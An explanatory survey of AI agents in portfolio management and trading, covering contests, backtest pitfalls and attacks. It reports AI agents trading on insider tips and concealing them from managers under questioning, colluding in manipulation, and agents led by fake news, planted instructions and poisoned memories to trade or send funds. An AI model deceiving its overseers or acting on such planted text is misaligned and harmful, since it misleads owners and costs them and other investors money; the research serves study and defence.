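Pension funds and endowments face the slower decision of how to divide their money among shares, bonds, gold and other assets. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a system that gives this work to 44 agents. One classifies the state of the economy. Others estimate the return on each of 18 kinds of asset and how those assets move together. Then 21 agents each build a portfolio by a different method, ranging from an equal split to elaborate mathematical optimisation. One of the 21 looks for a method the system does not yet use, and another builds the portfolio least like the rest.

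The 21 agents review each other's proposals and vote on them. A final agent, acting as chief investment officer, combines the proposals and writes a memo for the investment committee. In the terms used earlier, this is closest to approval of each trade, because people can still reject the result.

An institution's investment policy statement sets out what the institution may own, what return it wants and how much risk it will accept. Ang and colleagues govern their agents with the same statement that guides human managers. In their example, the agents may invest only in the 18 kinds of asset and must keep the portfolio's expected tracking error to 6% or less. Tracking error measures how much the gap between a portfolio's returns and a benchmark's varies, and the benchmark here is a standard mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds. Other limits are targets that the agents may miss if they explain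 why.

Ang and colleagues ran the system in March 2026. It chose a portfolio with an expected volatility of 7.5%, below its target range of 8% to 12%. In a simulation covering 1996 to 2026, the portfolio's worst fall was 25.6%, slightly beyond the target of 25%. The committee decides whether to accept or reject such departures. Ang and colleagues warn that a committee could approve the memo without examining it, and suggest that members record a response to each departure.

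The vote had less influence on the final portfolio than the memo might suggest. The agents ranked a method called maximum diversification first, but the final agent gave it a weight of only 3.1%. It gave the largest weight, 11.1%, to a method they had ranked 19th out of 21. Ang and colleagues defend this as intentional, because the vote is meant to screen and improve the proposals, while the final agent favours portfolios close to the average of all 21.

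They are more worried about shared errors. If every agent uses the same language model, 21 methods may amount to "a single hidden bet". Using models from several companies would help. So would keeping the calculations in ordinary code, as this system already does.

After each rebalancing, another agent, the meta agent, compares the other agents' forecasts over the previous three years with what happened, looks for recurring mistakes, and changes those agents' prompts and code. Only changes above a set threshold of importance need a person's approval, but the system logs every change. The meta agent cannot edit the policy statement or the instructions for complying with it.

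This makes a one-time approval much less meaningful. A committee might approve a system in March and be supervising a noticeably different one by September, even though the policy statement hasn't changed. Small edits could add up to a large change without any one of them needing approval. One remedy would be to run the system regularly on a fixed set of test cases, which Ang and colleagues already recommend for when a provider updates the underlying model.

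The meta agent also has weak evidence to learn from. Three years is a short record for investments of this kind, and some apparent mistakes will be bad luck. The meta agent tests possible edits on historical data, but Ang and colleagues say such tests are unreliable wherever a language model exercises judgement. They expect it will take some time to tell whether the edits improve results. They present their March run as an illustration and do not claim it shows that the system beats human managers.

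### Contests with real money

Alpha Arena's first season lasted 17 days, and all six models received the same instructions and data. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese account of the contest, puts the leverage limit at 20 times. The best-known result is that two Chinese models made money and four American ones lost heavily. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances that Nof1's founder shared. Sina gives different figures for the four losing models and ranks them in a different order.

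| Model | Final balance, from $10,000 (ForkLog) | Return implied by that balance | Return reported by Sina |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22.3% | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +4.9% | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42.0% | −30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −45.6% | −56.7% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −57.9% | −45.3% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −58.7% | −62.7% |

The six together lost between 28% and 30% of their money by either set of figures. Claude's account was up 23% shortly before its Bitcoin trade closed, but about two weeks later it had a large loss.

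The models traded very differently under the same instructions. Qwen made 43 trades and Gemini made 238. Claude rarely bet on falling prices, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often did. Qwen took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's, and reported the highest confidence. Nof1 found that the models' stated confidence seemed unrelated to their results, even though its instructions tied position size partly to confidence. Small changes in wording also altered the models' behaviour, so these differences may not persist under another prompt.

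Season 1.5 began on 20 November 2025 and ran until early December. Eight models traded tokens that tracked US technology shares, such as Nvidia and Tesla, and a US stock index. Each model had $10,000 in each of four competitions, for a total of $320,000 across all eight. According to ForkLog, the baseline competition gave models news, memory and a chance to learn from their results; Monk Mode emphasised protecting capital; Situational Awareness showed each model its rivals' results; and Max Leverage required high leverage in every trade.

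Only six of the 32 results were profitable, according to Sina, and the accounts together lost about a third of their money. The best model, Grok 4.20, gained 12.1% across the four competitions and 34.6% in one of them, Situational Awareness, where it made 158 trades. Qwen made 1,418 trades in that competition under the same instructions. It had won the first season while trading infrequently, so its low trading frequency was evidently not a fixed trait.

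Fees explain part of the losses. In Nof1's early tests, agents took many tiny profits that fees then erased, and the company rewrote its instructions to encourage fewer, larger trades. Leverage makes this worse because exchanges charge fees on the whole position rather than on the trader's stake. At a fee of 0.045% on each order, the rate at which Barton and colleagues' simulated fleet started, Claude's Bitcoin trade would have cost about $61, or 0.6% of its account. Making 238 trades of that size would have cost more than $14,000, which is more than the entire stake. (Gemini's positions were generally smaller.)

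By the test in the previous section, the season was also far too short to rank the models by skill. The six models' results were not independent either, because all six traded the same six coins and a fall in Bitcoin can hurt most of them at once. Nof1 acknowledged these limits and saw the rankings change from one test run to another.

A season with longer trials would help, but Season 2 had not started by late November 2026. Sina reports that the new season will concentrate on Nof1's own models and allow web searches and longer reasoning. A group called Flat Circle has tracked 11 contests of this kind, and the median model made money in only two. This is better evidence than any one winner's return, although contests that ran in the same falling market would tend to show losses together.

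Barton and colleagues report on a larger sample, the 3,505 agents in the 21-day event described earlier. Only 16.2% made a profit, and the median agent lost about half its money. The agents all used the same model, so differences among them came from their owners' settings, timing and luck. The market was unusually harsh, with high fees and a rule that periodically eliminated the weakest token, so agents would not necessarily do as badly trading shares in large companies.

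Their later fleet on Hyperliquid had much lower fees and still did badly. Over four days in August 2026, its agents made money on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human retail traders. Over the week, 15% of the agents were in profit, compared with 53% of the human accounts. The human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard data and may have been better than average. But the simulation favoured the agents, because it assumed their orders filled at the quoted price and ignored the regular payments on perpetual futures. Even without fees, the fleet would have lost $148,000 between 8 June and 26 July.

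### Tests with newer models and fixed rules

The models in Alpha Arena's published seasons date from 2025, so their losses are weak evidence of how current models would do. Most of the agents in the 2026 Hyperliquid fleet used a newer model, Qwen3.7-Plus, but the fleet was not a comparison of the leading systems. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 situations from the fleet to several frontier models. They found no statistically significant difference in the quality of the models' decisions, although some families of models chose much more consistently than others. This suggests that replacing one leading model with another would not by itself have fixed the fleet's results, though a model could still have a small advantage, or a larger one over longer investments.

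Live benchmarks let researchers repeat such comparisons as models improve. Agent Market Arena, which Qian, Peng and colleagues introduced in *When Agents Trade* (2025), is one of the more carefully designed. It gives every agent the same daily market summary, which financial experts have checked, and tracks each agent's decisions across several markets. Researchers can change the underlying model while keeping the rest of the agent the same, or do the reverse. DeepFund, another benchmark that Zhu and Cai review, records fund recommendations in real time, so nobody can revise them once the outcome is known.

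Forecasts of future returns have been less impressive than many historical tests. Zhu and Cai cite Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), who collected daily stock recommendations from language models before the returns were known. The models favoured large, fast-growing companies whose shares had already been rising. After adjusting for those characteristics, the researchers found no statistically significant excess return. The study was preliminary and used prompts typical of household investors, so it does not show what a professional system could do.

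AI may have a clearer advantage in understanding news than in profiting from it. Koijen and Levy (2026), also in the review, tested agents on company earnings announcements after finalizing the agents' instructions. The agents' analysis explained close to 20% of the differences in share-price reactions, compared with about 8% for a standard benchmark. But part of those reactions happened before anyone could have traded on the analysis.

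### Why backtests flatter language models

A backtest applies a strategy to past prices to see what it would have earned. A language model's training data may cover the test period. Suppose a researcher asks a model trained on text up to 2025 whether to buy Nvidia shares in January 2023. Even if the prompt contains only news from before that date, the model has probably learned that Nvidia's shares rose enormously afterwards, so it can recommend them without any ability to predict prices.

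Hiding the company's name and the date helps, but the model may still recognise the episode from the figures. Zhu and Cai cite Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2026), who show that models can recall financial facts from their training period and that masking obvious identifiers is not enough to prevent this. Ang and colleagues hide names and standardise their inputs, but do not claim that this eliminates the problem.

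A cleaner solution is to train a series of models, each on text that ends at a different date, and test each one only on later events. Kelly and colleagues (2026) did this and still found useful financial signals. But their models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the results do not directly show what the commercial models would have earned. Testing a current model on future events also avoids the leakage, but researchers must wait for the results.

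Errors in dates can have the same effect in strategies that don't use a language model. Zhu and Cai describe a machine-learning strategy whose reported excess return disappeared when Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025) corrected the strategy to use data only after the data became available. The journal that published the original paper later issued an expression of concern about it.

Poorly chosen test days can also inflate an agent's score. On 2 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* reported that in 26 of 28 runs, agents ranking futures contracts scored substantially better on randomly chosen days than in private tests. A randomly chosen day can fall between two days that the developers used to build the agent, so the test partly measures performance in familiar conditions. Testing on a later block of time narrowed the gap.

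Published studies often leave out the details needed to detect such problems. Zhu and Cai report an audit by Xia and colleagues (2026) of 77 studies of trading agents. Only 19 had agents that chose actions and then responded to the results. Of those, two clearly separated earlier data from later data, and one explicitly modelled trading costs. None gave enough information for someone else to fully replay the experiment.

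### What the September 2026 review concludes

Zhu and Cai reviewed research available up to 31 August 2026 to assess whether AI can produce lasting profits after costs in shares and cryptocurrency. To meet their standard, a return must be higher than the investor's risks would explain, persist across different market conditions, and remain positive at a stated amount of capital. They conclude that the public evidence does not show any general type of AI system meeting that standard.

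Studies have found progress in the steps before a trade. Machine-learning models have improved forecasts of share returns in large historical tests, and language models can extract useful information from news. Some methods also build better portfolios when researchers include trading costs in their training. There is much weaker evidence that these gains survive actual trading for long enough to matter, and the evidence for cryptocurrency is weaker still.

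In another study covered by the review, Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) found that hedge funds using AI initially outperformed other funds, but that their advantage declined over time, even among early adopters. The finding does not show that AI caused the early gains, since the funds that adopted it first may have differed in other ways.

AI trading could still be profitable despite this evidence. A firm with a successful agent would have good reason to keep its methods secret, because others could copy its trades if it published them. Zhu and Cai accept that such firms may exist, but outsiders cannot use undisclosed results to judge an agent they are offered.

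## Attacks on an agent's data, memory and keys

The agents in these contests lost money without anyone attacking them. An attacker can target the data an agent reads, such as news and prices, its memory, such as records of past trades, or its credentials, such as a broker login or a wallet's private key. False news usually leads to a bad trade, which still leaves the owner with something of value. Control of a wallet is more serious because, as Gong (2026) notes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, a wallet signature can move assets immediately, whereas a trading signal can be wrong without moving any. Corrupted memory can cause either kind of loss, sometimes long after the attack.

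### False news and planted instructions

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in what the agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from the owner. A fake headline works without containing instructions, because the agent's job is to trade on the news.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, compared planted instructions with fabricated information on a simple agent that followed price trends in 15 US stocks. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, fast and cheap OpenAI model of the kind a retail customer might use. An attack counted as successful if it changed the agent's decision or the number of shares. Planted instructions succeeded in 14% of runs and fabricated information in 62%. When the researchers repeated the decisions 150 times without an attack, none changed, so random variation does not explain these results.

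Two short, false reports of wrongdoing by a company's executives changed the agent's decision every time, on all 15 stocks. In a smaller test, surrounding a fabricated item with 240 other headlines did not change its effect. One false report stopped working when the researchers removed details that made it look like professional news but kept the claim the same. The agent was reacting to how credible the report looked and had no way to check the claim.

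The 14% figure is weak evidence about agents with wallets, because this agent could only return a trading decision. A planted instruction could not have made it send money.

More capable models resisted the attacks only somewhat better. Five of the strongest attacks succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored fake items that carried an explicit warning label, but the same items changed its decision 46% of the time when they looked like ordinary headlines. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three sold their whole position after a fake headline, and again after reading a fake press release from 2000 that had deceived human investors and cut the market value of Emulex, a US technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.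 A more capable model may detect that a planted figure contradicts prices it already has, but it cannot determine from the text of a report whether an executive has really been arrested.

The victim does not always lose money. Wang and Saxena ran a two-month backtest with $10,000 accounts that could borrow another $10,000. A single fake item made little difference to the average result, and a sustained campaign of false good news left the accounts $1,309 better off on average, mostly because one stock rose sharply. But each piece of false good news led the agent to put about $16,000 into a trade the attacker had chosen. An attacker with enough capital could buy first and sell to the agents at a higher price.

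### Why corrupted memory lasts

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, write the information behind an agent's decision at step *t* as

*c*ₜ = (*p*ₜ, *d*ₜ, *k*, *h*ₜ),

where *p* is the user's request, *d* is outside data, *k* is fixed knowledge and *h* is the history of past interactions. A prompt injection in a web page alters *d*, and its influence normally ends when the agent moves on to other data. A planted memory alters *h*, which the agent carries into the next step. One false record can therefore affect every later decision for which the agent retrieves it. It also looks like the agent's own experience, so a warning to distrust strangers' messages may not cover it.

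The researchers first attacked ElizaOS, a popular framework for building crypto agents. They replied to an agent's post on X with a request for a small payment, and the agent sent them real money. ElizaOS hides private keys from the language model, but this did not prevent misuse because the component that held the key carried out every payment instruction from the model. The researchers then marked text from X as untrusted and told the model not to follow instructions in it, which stopped this attack.

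Those precautions failed against planted memories. ElizaOS kept conversations from all users and platforms in one shared store, and the researchers planted a false history in it through the chat service Discord. When a different user, who had never seen the planted text, later made a legitimate transfer request on X, the agent sent the funds to the researchers' address. The funds were test currency.

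To measure the problem more widely, the team built CrAIBench, a set of simulated crypto tasks including transfers, trades and votes. They tested four models on 135 multi-step tasks with 564 attack cases, using three sets of instructions: a basic set, one with a security warning, and one that required the user's confirmation before any transaction. The table gives attack success rates on the 78 trading tasks, and its last column shows how many of those tasks each model completed when there was no attack.

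| Model | Prompt injection, security warning | Planted memory, security warning | Planted memory, confirmation required | Tasks completed without attack, confirmation required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 94% | 54% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 74% | 44% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 64% | 45% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.3% | 57% | 36% | 78% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted nearly every prompt injection but followed more than half of the planted memories. Requiring user confirmation reduced the damage, but three of the four models then completed few ordinary tasks, probably because they paused for confirmation and the benchmark had no user to give it.

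These rates apply only once a false memory is in place, so they don't measure how often an attacker could plant one. The benchmark also placed memories beside the user's request and prompt injections in data from tools, and models may give more weight to text beside the request. On the other hand, the prompt injections had more persuasive wording. All four models are now old, so the gap between the two attacks is more informative than the exact percentages.

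Further training was the most effective defence in the study. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on blockchain tasks that included planted memories. The attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model completed slightly more ordinary tasks. But this test used only 31 single-step tasks, and an attacker who knew about the training might find a type of attack it did not cover.

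A false memory can do damage even if it contains no instructions. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) falsified the holdings shown to agents during a one-month backtest on US stocks. One agent was repeatedly shown shares it had already sold, so it kept selling them. Because the test allowed short selling, the agent built up a large bet against a rising market and turned $5,000 into $1,929. Its average position was more than six times its capital, which a real broker's margin rules would probably have prevented. Another agent was always shown that it held none of a certain stock, so it kept buying more. The stock rose and the agent earned 9.8% instead of 7.8%, so an owner who monitored only profits would have seen no sign of a problem.

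### Two documented losses

AIXBT is an AI agent known for its commentary on crypto markets, and it had a wallet for building model portfolios. On 18 March 2025 it sent about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000, to an attacker. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) suggested that the attacker had used social media posts to coax the agent into sending the ether. But it also quoted the agent's maintainer, who blamed a "dashboard access hack" and denied that anyone had manipulated the agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* likewise describes an alleged break-in to the dashboard, where the attacker queued two fraudulent prompts.

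If the maintainer is right, this was theft, and the instruction came through the owner's own control panel. Even a model that ignored instructions from strangers might then have sent the money. The Block noted that nobody had yet published a detailed technical account, so the model may instead have been tricked.

The agent Lobstar Wilde gave away more without any theft. According to ForkLog, its developer, Nick Pash, gave it an X account and a wallet holding $50,000 of cryptocurrency on 20 February 2026. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. It began sending small amounts of the token to people who begged for them. On 22 February, someone asked for about $320, and the agent sent every token it had.

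The agent valued the gift at a quarter of a million dollars in its own post. Pash, writing as pashpashpash, put it at about $450,000 in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The recipient probably could not have sold that many tokens at the quoted price.

Pash suspected a prompt injection at first, but traced the loss to a software fault. An overlong tool name had crashed the agent's session, and he had to start a new one. OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent, normally prompts it to save important facts before condensing a long conversation, but the crash bypassed this step. The agent reread its old messages and relearned its habit of giving, but not that it already owned about 52 million tokens. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance only afterwards, and mistook the whole balance for the new purchase. If the beggar's story about an uncle with tetanus was a lie, trickery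 accounts for about $300 of the loss and error for the rest.

### When false data becomes market abuse

Surveillance for market manipulation has traditionally focused on orders and trades. The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, says in its exploratory study *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that this may leave a gap. Trading models draw on social media and other largely unregulated sources, so someone can move a price by changing what the models read. In April 2025, a false post about US tariffs moved the whole US stock market within minutes. The AFM argues that surveillance must therefore move towards "detecting manipulation at the data layer".

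In the attack that Wang and Saxena studied, the attacker only publishes a false post. The victims' agents place the orders, and every order is a genuine attempt to buy or sell, so a surveillance system that examined only those orders might find nothing deceptive. An investigator would have to connect the trades to the post, and the post to someone who meant to mislead the market or profited from doing so.

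The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers misleading orders and trades, as well as "any other behaviour" that sends false signals to the market. The AFM suggests that this phrase may need reinterpretation to make sure it covers poisoned datasets and misinformation that materially affect prices. Covering fake news probably requires little reinterpretation, since the regulation already treats knowingly spreading false information about a security as manipulation. Text that someone plants on a forum for models to absorb in training is a harder case, because the trades might come months later and it would be difficult to prove that the text had changed a price. The AFM also warns that poisoned data makes it harder to reconstruct why a model reached its decision.

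### What the defences stop

Permission limits are the best protection against outright theft, because they still work when an attack manipulates the model's output. An owner can give an agent a key that allows trades but not withdrawals, as the organisers of the 3,505-agent event did. An attacker who controls the agent then cannot withdraw its funds, but can still promote a thinly traded token and sell it to the agent at an inflated price.

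Memory needs similar separation. If ElizaOS had kept a separate memory for each user, the message on Discord could not have redirected another user's payment. The agent's software also needs isolation from the rest of the computer. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examined the code of seven published designs and found that two ran model-written code without isolating it, which could expose any keys stored on the machine.

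An allow-list restricts transfers to addresses the owner has approved in advance. It would have blocked the AIXBT transfer if the attacker could not edit the list from the same dashboard. It would not have suited Lobstar Wilde, which existed partly to give money to strangers. Patlan and colleagues note that allow-lists are also impractical for people who often pay new addresses.

A spending cap of $500 per transfer would have worked better for Lobstar Wilde. It would have allowed the $300 gift and blocked the transfer of the whole balance, as long as ordinary code calculated the tokens' value. A cap on each transfer still allows many small thefts, so the owner needs a daily limit too. For trades, Wang and Saxena propose limiting how far one unconfirmed report can change a portfolio, though they have not tested this. With a cap of 5% of buying power, a fake headline could have moved at most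 $1,000 in their backtest, instead of $16,000.

Trusted data sources are harder to establish. An agent that acted only on official company filings would avoid most fake news, but could not act on true reports until the company confirmed them. Even a reliable source can carry a false story. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. Checking a second source would have exposed the hoax, unless that source had copied the first. None of the 15 designs in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* both checks where a report came from and confirms it with another source.

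In one of Wang and Saxena's tests, dividing the work among several agents made attacks less successful, but only in some arrangements. When three analyst agents worked separately and another agent combined their views for the trader, attacks succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 75% for a single agent. When the analysts debated instead, the rate was 74%, because the discussion produced an apparent consensus around the false story. The test covered only eight stocks. The analysts also all read the same news feed, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

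None of these measures corrects a false memory. Ordinary code can check holdings by reading the balance from the broker or blockchain before and after each trade, which would have shown how few tokens Lobstar Wilde had just bought. A planted instruction is harder to catch because there may be no outside record of what the owner wanted. The software can ask the owner to confirm a risky payment through a separate channel, such as a phone notification, but Patlan and colleagues consider this a last resort because it defeats the purpose of automation. The notification should take the amount and destination from the transaction itself, since an agent with a corrupted memory may describe the payment wrongly.

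## Insider dealing, manipulation and collusion that nobody ordered

An agent can break market law even if nobody has attacked it and its owner hasn't asked for anything illegal. An owner can lawfully tell an agent to make as much money as it can, but some very profitable trades are illegal, and the account balance doesn't show which trades broke the law.

### Three illegal ways to profit

Insider dealing means trading on important information the public does not yet have. In the US, someone must also have breached a duty of trust by using the information or passing it on. Suppose an agent with access to a bank's email reads that a client will offer $30 a share tomorrow for a company whose shares trade at $20. If the agent buys 1,000 shares today, its owner gains about $10,000, which the people who sold the shares would otherwise have received.

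Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone trades against them. An agent that wants to sell 1,000 shares at $50 might first place orders to buy 50,000 at slightly lower prices. Other traders see what looks like heavy demand and raise their own bids to $50.10. The agent sells to them, makes an extra $100 and cancels its buy orders.

Rivals collude when they hold back from competing so that each earns more. Suppose two funds know that an asset trading at $100 is really worth $112, and that each unit either of them buys raises the price for both by one cent. If each fund buys the amount that earns it the most given what the other buys, each buys 400 units, the price rises to $108 and each earns $1,600. If they agree to buy only 300 each, the price rises only to $106 and each earns $1,800. But either fund could cheat by buying 450 while the other keeps to 300.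 The cheat would then earn $2,025 and its partner $1,350. A human cartel therefore usually needs an agreement and some way to punish cheats.

### From a profit goal to an illegal trade

A program can find an illegal strategy by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result and repeats the actions that earned high rewards. If the reward is profit, the program may discover that prices tend to improve after it places a large order and cancels it. It can learn this sequence, which is known as spoofing, without any concept of what spoofing is.

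Hall traces the problem to the choice of reward. Individual traders want returns, while the public wants a stable and efficient market. A reward that serves both at first may stop doing so once a powerful learning system pursues it. In a deliberately pessimistic scenario set ten years from now, the AFM describes agents that "simply learn that certain sequences of actions systematically move prices" in profitable ways.

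Language models can usually explain why insider dealing is illegal, so they would rarely do it out of ignorance. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) placed models in a corporate role with an ordinary instruction to pursue profit. In ambiguous cases, the models acknowledged the risks, then rationalised permissive conclusions. The study compares this with the psychologist Ziva Kunda's account of how people can reason towards the conclusion they want while believing they are objective. A trading agent that reasoned this way could recognise a tip as probable inside information and still find a reason to trade on it.

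### Tests with an inside tip

In the best-known test, in 2023, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave GPT-4 a simulated job as an investment manager. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how the model, under pressure to perform, traded on an insider's tip and then reported the trade to a fictional manager without disclosing the tip. The prompt did not tell it to lie. How often it made the trade depended heavily on its instructions, which ranged from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging such trades.

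GPT-4 is long out of date, but researchers still use the scenario. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, ran it on seven freely downloadable models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. Each model saw a public recommendation to hold a share and a private tip about an imminent merger. The researchers tested four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure, such as a threat to survival or a low risk of detection, and ran every combination 100 times.

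They also compared single agents with teams of three. In each team, one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the third made the trade and reported to the manager.

| Result | Single agent | Team of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip in its report, among runs with such a trade | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept hiding it under direct questioning, among runs with a deceptive report | 96.5% | 99.8% |
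| Did all of these, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Single agents and teams that traded on the tip hid it about equally often. Teams did worse mainly because they made the trade nearly twice as often. This may have been because the agent placing the order received the tip from other agents as part of a recommendation, so no single agent had to take every step from receiving the tip to placing the order.

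A threat to survival had the largest effect, with teams trading on the tip in 95.6% of runs and single agents in 41.5%. Ethical instructions had little effect on the teams, which still hid the tip to the end in 80% of those runs.

None of the seven models was among the leading systems of 2026, so these rates are weak evidence about what the best current models would do. Newer models may also have been trained on descriptions of Apollo's scenario and recognise it as a test.

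Shkolnikov doubts that such experiments reveal an intention to deceive. He imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it would make the trade and deny it, without intending to mislead anyone. He adds that the experimenters in Apollo's test supplied the role and its goal. The random sampling that selects each word could also have produced an evasive answer even if the model gave a truthful one a higher probability.

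He proposes comparing how strongly a model favours denying a trade it made with how strongly it favours admitting to one it did not make. Both statements would be false, but only the denial protects its gains, so a preference for the denial would be evidence that the benefit of deceiving influences the model's answer. His own experiments on two families of models gave mixed results. Some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without that influence, but in other tests, what the recipient knew affected whether the model favoured a deceptive answer. The people who sold the shares lose the same amount whether or not the benefit of deceiving influenced the model, but the difference matters more to a court that must decide whether anyone intended to break the law.

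Training can reduce the behaviour. Onyame and colleagues trained a small model in each family on examples of honest answers, none of them about insider trading. They gave the other models the same kind of training. In a second stage, they had each of these models write its own answers and adjusted its word-by-word probabilities towards those of the small honest model. The share of team runs in which deception lasted to the end fell from 62% to 15%, and scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests changed little. The second stage did not always help. In one condition where the risk of detection was high, teams built on the smallest Llama model traded on the tip in 15% of runs after the honesty training alone and 20% after both stages.

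### Requests to push the price of silver

Nobody in the merger tests asked the agents to break the law. *A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026) tests what happens when another trader does. Its simulation draws on a US lawsuit over the price of silver, whose complaint quotes chats between traders at major banks who coordinated their trades. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, took the place of a Deutsche Bank trader and received requests, based on a UBS trader's messages, to help move the price.

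The agent could see its clients' stop-loss orders. Pushing the price low enough to trigger those orders forces the clients to sell. For each style of wording, Margolin ran ten simulated careers of six requests each and counted how often the agent traded in the direction UBS requested.

The agent went along with 5% of requests when they were worded plainly, such as "Can you help me push silver down?" It went along with 25% when UBS stressed the losses that both desks faced. When UBS also made the agent responsible for preventing those losses, it went along with 33%, and the clients' simulated losses from triggered orders rose from $0.76 million to $2.81 million. Stressing possible gains had no statistically significant effect. Almost all the cooperation came at the first two requests, but every run presented the requests in the same sequence, so the later ones may have been harder to join.

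Pressure from the agent's management raised its trading volume 10 to 19 times but did not make it collude more. In the merger tests, however, a threat to survival greatly increased illegal trades. The effect of pressure evidently varies across models and settings.

Margolin found that the wording worked mainly through the accumulated conversation, so a filter that checks messages one at a time could miss its effect. The study is still in progress, and a trade in the requested direction does not prove that the agent meant to collude. But the market and trading instructions were the same under every wording, so the difference between 5% and 33% is good evidence that wording affected what this model did.

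### A market in which programs learn to collude

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) shows in a simulated market that trading programs can come to share cartel profits even when they cannot exchange messages.

In each period, traders buy and sell a new asset that expires when the period ends, such as an option close to expiry. Its value *v* varies around an average of 1. A few informed speculators, two in the main version, know *v* in advance. Each speculator chooses an order *x* and earns (*v* − *p*)*x*, where *p* is the price. Noise traders buy and sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as a need for cash.

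Another group of investors ignores news about the value and buys when the price is below average. These might be retail customers who follow chart patterns. Their demand is

*z* = −*ξ*(*p* − 1),

where *ξ* measures how strongly they respond to the price. Finally, a market maker sees *y*, the combined order of the speculators and noise traders, and sets the price that minimises the expected value of

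(*y* + *z*)² + *θ*(*p* − *v*)².

The first term penalizes absorbing whatever the other traders leave unmatched. The second, which has a small weight *θ*, penalizes setting a price far from the true value. When *ξ* is large, the first term dominates and the price is close to 1 + *y*/*ξ*, so each extra unit bought raises the price by a nearly fixed amount. This is the case for the two funds described earlier, where each fund's purchases raise the price for both.

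Dou and colleagues then had programs play the speculators, using Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of estimates, called Q-values, of the long-run profit from placing a given order in a given situation. The situation consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. With 3,100 possible situations and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. After each trade, the program updates one of them:

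*Q*ₜ₊₁(*s*, *x*) = (1 − *α*) *Q*ₜ(*s*, *x*) + *α* [*π*ₜ + *ρ* max *Q*ₜ(*s*′, *x*′)].

Here *s* is the situation the program faced and *x* is the order it placed. *Q*ₜ(*s*, *x*) is its old estimate, and *π*ₜ is the profit it just made. The next situation is *s*′, and the "max" term is the highest estimate in the table for any order *x*′ in that situation. This term estimates the program's profit from then on if it chooses well. The discount factor *ρ*, 0.95 in the main version, makes future profit count a little less than immediate profit. The learning rate *α*, 0.01 here, sets how far one new result shifts the old estimate.

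Suppose the old estimate is 1,000, the trade earns 100 and the best estimate for the next situation is also 1,000. The new evidence is worth 100 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 1,050. The program gives it a weight of 1%, so the entry rises from 1,000 to 1,000.5.

At first the programs choose most orders at random. The share of random orders gradually falls to zero, and the programs increasingly choose the order with the highest estimate. The formula has no term for rivals, and the programs have no information that any exist.

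Dou and colleagues measure collusion as

Δ = (*π*ᶜ − *π*ᴺ) / (*π*ᴹ − *π*ᴺ),

where *π*ᶜ is the speculators' actual profit, *π*ᴺ is the profit under competition and *π*ᴹ is the profit of a perfect cartel. Full competition gives 0 and a perfect cartel gives 1. In the example with two funds, the competitive profit was $1,600 each and the cartel profit was $1,800, so a profit of $1,750 would give a Δ of 0.75.

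The programs reached about that level in a market with little noise trading and a large *ξ*, where their profits were about 10% above the competitive level. A high score corresponds to a small gain in profit here because, with only two traders and a fixed effect on the price, even a perfect cartel earns 12.5% more than traders who compete.

### Two routes to higher profits

In the market with little noise, the programs sustained collusion through punishment. Both usually placed restrained orders, so the price moved only moderately towards the asset's true value. A large price move indicated that one of them had traded more aggressively. In the next period both traded aggressively, which reduced their profits, and then they returned to restrained orders.

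To test this, Dou and colleagues added unexpected noise orders after the programs had finished learning. The programs did not react to tiny price changes. They reacted to larger changes about equally strongly, whatever their size, as expected under a trigger rule. When the researchers instead hid the last price from the programs, Δ fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the programs relied on the price to sustain the collusion.

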